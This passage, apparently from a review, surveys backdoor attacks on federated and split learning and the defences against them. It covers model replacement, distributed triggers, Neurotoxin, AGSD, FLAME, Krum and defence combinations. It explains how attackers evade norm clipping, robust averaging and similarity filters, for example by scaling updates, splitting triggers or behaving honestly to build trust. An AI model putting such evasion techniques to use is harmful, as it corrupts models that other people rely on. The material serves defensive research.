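The heart-signal study assumed that every client could be trusted, and the device comparison ran no attacks. Gao, Doan and colleagues published their review of backdoor attacks in July 2020, between the two studies. They sort the attacks by where the attacker gets in: the code of a machine-learning library, a company hired to do the training, a ready-made model that others reuse, data collected from the public, collaborative learning, or the memory of a machine already running the model. Collaborative learning includes federated and split learning. The review also counts training on encrypted data as collaborative learning, because there too the defender cannot check the data for tampering.

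### Why privacy makes defence harder

A server that cannot inspect the clients' data could examine the trained model instead, but most methods of doing so need at least a few clean samples, which a server that collects no data may not have. Gao, Doan and colleagues name DeepInspect as the exception. It needs no data because it reconstructs training data from the model, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping data on the client. Their summary table lists four kinds of possible countermeasure against a malicious training contractor, but only one, inspecting the model before it is used, against a malicious participant in collaborative learning.

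Secure aggregation, an extra privacy measure, also hides the individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 70, the server receives 73 and −65, which add up to the correct total of 8 without revealing either update. This also hides an attacker's update, because if three clients have updates of 1, 1 and 10, the server can compute only their sum, 12.

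A master's thesis, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, found that adding noise to updates or masking them also obscures the statistics that detectors rely on, causing more false alarms and missed attacks. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) deals with backdoor attacks on federated learning with differential privacy.

The argument is strongest for secure aggregation. The need for clean samples is easier to meet, since a server can often gather a few of its own, and later defences have worked with 50 to 2,000 images.

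### Attacks by one client or several

The review's main evidence is an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues called model replacement, in which a malicious client scales up the update from a backdoored model. When a single malicious client took part in one round, the attack success rate on the shared model was 100% immediately afterwards. The rate then fell as training continued, presumably because the honest clients' data did not reinforce the backdoor. An attacker with no more than 1% of the clients could plant a backdoor and leave the model about as accurate as a clean one.

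Later attacks were designed to last longer. Neurotoxin, for example, mainly changes weights that honest clients rarely change, so that further honest training is less likely to erase the backdoor (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

Xie and colleagues, also cited in the review, divided the trigger among several clients. If the full trigger is four stickers on a road sign, each malicious client trains with only one. One sticker has little effect on the shared model, but the model misclassifies a sign with all four. This attack succeeded more often than earlier ones and was less affected by averaging rules designed to resist manipulation.

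Gao, Doan and colleagues are sceptical of the defences available in 2020. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) had tested two of them, norm clipping and weak differential privacy. Norm clipping limits the length of each update u to a chosen maximum C:

u′ = u × min(1, C / ‖u‖)

With 20 clients and C = 1, clipping shrinks an update of length 20 to length 1, so it can move the average by at most 0.05. But the attacker can send an update of length 1 in the same direction every round, while honest updates partly cancel each other out. Weak differential privacy adds noise to blur the attacker's contribution, but less than a useful privacy guarantee would require. According to the review, both defenses may limit an attack to some extent, but an attacker can evade them with slightly more effort.

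It considers robust averaging ineffective. Robust averaging rules replace the ordinary average with something less sensitive to extreme values. Krum, for example, adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the smallest total. Krum is good at rejecting an update that would wreck the model, but a backdoor may need only a modest change.

The review also describes a more encouraging result from federated meta-learning, in which each client adapts the shared model to its own task. Chen and colleagues designed a form of this adaptation that also weakens backdoors, reducing attack success to about 20% on two image datasets. The defence runs on the clients, which have their own data, so the server does not need to inspect anything.

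### Backdoors in split learning

The review counts split learning as collaborative learning, but its table lists no attack under the name "split learning". Besides attacks on federated learning, the table's entry for collaborative learning includes one attack on feature-partitioned learning, where participants hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop with customers in common might. Such systems often resemble split learning because each participant processes its own part of the input and passes on the result.

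Data poisoning should work in split learning almost as it does in federated learning, because the server trains its layers on whatever activations a client sends. In the basic version, the server receives the labels but can't identify false ones without the inputs.

Model poisoning changes more in split learning. When clients take turns, each passes its layers directly to the next, so there is no averaging to dilute a malicious change. There are also no other updates from the same starting point to compare it with, which rules out methods such as Krum. But the attacker directly controls only the first few layers, and later clients may overwrite the backdoor, much as clients overwrote each other's classes in the tests on non-IID data. Splitfed learning restores averaging for the clients' layers, which may allow some federated defences to be used.

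### The defences that Nepal co-wrote

Nepal worked on three defences for federated learning with Kane Walter and Salil Kanhere, the first two also with Meisam Mohammady. "Optimally Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning" appeared online in 2023. Ali and colleagues class it as robust aggregation, which limits the influence of updates instead of trying to identify the malicious ones. They cite it in connection with a safeguard in their own defence that scales updates and adds noise to reduce the effect of any malicious update that gets through.

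The second paper, presented at the AsiaCCS conference in 2024, applies mode connectivity to the problem. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model from averaging two networks with different starting weights because the straight line between such networks usually passes through weights with a high loss. Mode connectivity is the discovery that a curved path with a low loss often exists. A common form of the curve is

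φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and θ is a third set of weights trained to keep the loss low along the way. At the midpoint, half of the result comes from θ. If θ has learned only from clean data, the model there can keep its accuracy on the proper task while losing much of the backdoor. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* reports this effect with a limited amount of clean data. The original technique joins two models, however, and federated learning produces many. Another group's defence, *FedMC*, extends it to many clients for this reason.

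The third paper, presented at ESORICS in 2024, is about defending against backdoors through layerwise similarity, which means comparing networks one layer at a time. Other researchers worked on both attack and defence. Nikolov, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) designed an attack called LayerDBA to evade similarity-based defences. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning* (2025) measures how differently clients' networks represent a sample of data, removes the outliers step by step, and reports better detection than earlier methods with little extra overhead.

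Nepal's fourth defence, written with Hassan Ali, Kanhere and Sanjay Jha, is Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense (AGSD). Many earlier defences group similar updates and keep the largest group, on the assumption that honest clients are in the majority. Ali and colleagues point out that this can fail when the server picks clients at random. In their standard test, 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round. Malicious clients will then outnumber honest ones in about a quarter of the rounds and tie with them in almost another quarter. AGSD therefore ignores the size of the groups:

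1. The server scales all the updates to the same length and averages them into a provisional model.
2. It sorts the updates into two groups, according to how they differ from the previous model and the provisional one.
3. It alters a few images, typically 50, so that the provisional model misclassifies them, and shows them to each client's model. Backdoored models tend to put the altered images in the attacker's target class, and to do so with unusual confidence. The server keeps the group that shows less of this behaviour.
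4. It maintains a trust score for each client over time, and excludes clients with a negative score even if they are in the chosen group.

Against four attacks on a traffic-sign dataset, AGSD kept attack success at 8% or less, with accuracy between 87% and 91%. FLAME, an earlier defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, allowed attack success of 99% or more for two of the four. Results also varied greatly with the attack. On CIFAR-10, a version of Krum that keeps several updates limited attack success to 3% for an attack with an invisible trigger, but allowed 97% for Neurotoxin.

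AGSD worked almost as well when the server used unrelated images, such as CIFAR-10 photographs to check traffic-sign classifiers, so the need for clean data is much less of an obstacle. The method still has to examine each client's model and recognise the client in later rounds, which secure aggregation would prevent. It also made each round of traffic-sign training take about five times as long.

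### Non-IID data

Honest updates differ more from each other on non-IID data, so a malicious one is harder to pick out. Ali and colleagues varied the share of each class's images that went to one group of clients. With a share of 0.5 and clean traffic-sign images on the server, AGSD blocked the attack completely and the model was 87% accurate. At 0.7, attack success was only 2%, but accuracy fell to 9%, too low for the model to be useful. With unrelated images on the server, accuracy at 0.7 was 54% and attack success was 45%.

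Plain averaging and the two other defences they tested stayed above 90% accuracy at 0.7, but had attack success rates of 96% or more. None of the methods gave a model that was both accurate and safe.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, report better results on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Their strongest defences limited attack success to 13–38%, with accuracy of 70–74%. They set the unevenness of the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions, using a value of 0.5. This value is not comparable with the similar-looking ones in Ali and colleagues' paper, because a higher value means more even data in a Dirichlet distribution but more uneven data in their scheme.

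### Attackers who know the defence

Gao, Doan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that attackers could adapt to a defence and that no single countermeasure stopped every backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues offer an explanation based on the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

δ = ‖average honest update − average malicious update‖

Filters and robust averaging work when δ is large, because a malicious update then stands out or exceeds a limit, whereas fine-tuning the shared model on clean data works when δ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easy to erase. Suppose a filter catches every attack with δ above 5 and fine-tuning erases every attack with δ below 3. An attacker could then evade both with a δ of 4. Better fine-tuning that erased every attack with δ up to 6 would close this gap. The authors conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap.

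They tested the idea with 20 clients on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knew the defence and its settings, and saw every honest update before sending its own. The fine-tuning used 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average client held. They considered a defence broken at 50% attack success.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it | Needed after adding fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning |
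|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | not broken by 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | not broken by 8 | 13.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | not broken by 8 | 35.5% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |

Multi-Metrics scores updates on three distance measures at once and keeps the 30% with the lowest scores. Median of means averages the updates within random groups, then takes the median of those averages.

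A single malicious client achieved 90% attack success against norm clipping alone and 97% against Krum alone, which supports the 2020 verdict on clipping and robust averaging. It also achieved 87% against fine-tuning alone, so the combinations succeed because they use both kinds of defence.

Some of the combinations counted as "not broken" still gave weak protection. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, more than a third of inputs with the trigger still produced the attacker's answer. The three successful combinations were between 75% and 80% accurate, compared with about 85% for an undefended model facing the same number of attackers. The authors designed attacks against 13 defences but tested them against only seven, and they expect the others to fail for similar reasons.

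AlignIns, one of the six they did not test, compares the directions and signs of updates. It did well against standard attacks in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026). On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it held the success rate of a simple visible-trigger attack to between 3% and 8% across three settings. The paper's own defence, FedDAB, held the rate to between 3% and 4%, while plain averaging allowed 92% to 98%.

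### Why published results disagree

The same table from 2026 gives an attack success rate of about 3% for FoolsGold, a defence against groups of malicious clients. Ali and colleagues found a rate of 100% for the same defence and the same basic attack on all three of their datasets. For Multi-Metrics, the hardest single defence to break in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, the 2026 table gives attack success rates between 48% and 85%. The experiments used different data, networks and groups of attackers, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other, but a low attack success rate in one paper is weak evidence of how the defence would perform elsewhere.

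Zhang and colleagues object that researchers usually test a defence in isolation against a few attacks, and that they study defences against data poisoning and model poisoning separately even though a server may face both. They therefore built a shared benchmark, FLPoison, which tests 15 attacks and 17 defences with three federated training algorithms and varying degrees of non-IID data. According to *FedMC*, most experiments make only 10% to 30% of the clients malicious, and defences become much less effective above that.

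A defence that fails against an attacker who sees every client's updates may still work in practice, because an ordinary client does not see them. Ali and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about AGSD but could not see other clients' updates. One kept its backdoored update close to a clean one, which gave 100% attack success against FLAME but at most 1% against AGSD. Others behaved honestly for 30 rounds to build up trust, and AGSD detected them once they began sending backdoored updates. To evade AGSD, an attacker has to blend in with the honest group and also pass the test with altered images, which is harder than doing only one of these.

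Fenaux and colleagues justify assuming a stronger attacker by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case so that a system will also withstand weaker attackers. With 8 of 20 clients malicious, their three best combinations kept the success rate of four published attacks to about 4% or less, except for model replacement against the version with Krum, where it was 22%.

Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics still conflict with secure aggregation because they compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Norm clipping is easier to reconcile with it, because a client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. But even with fine-tuning, norm clipping failed against four malicious clients out of 20.
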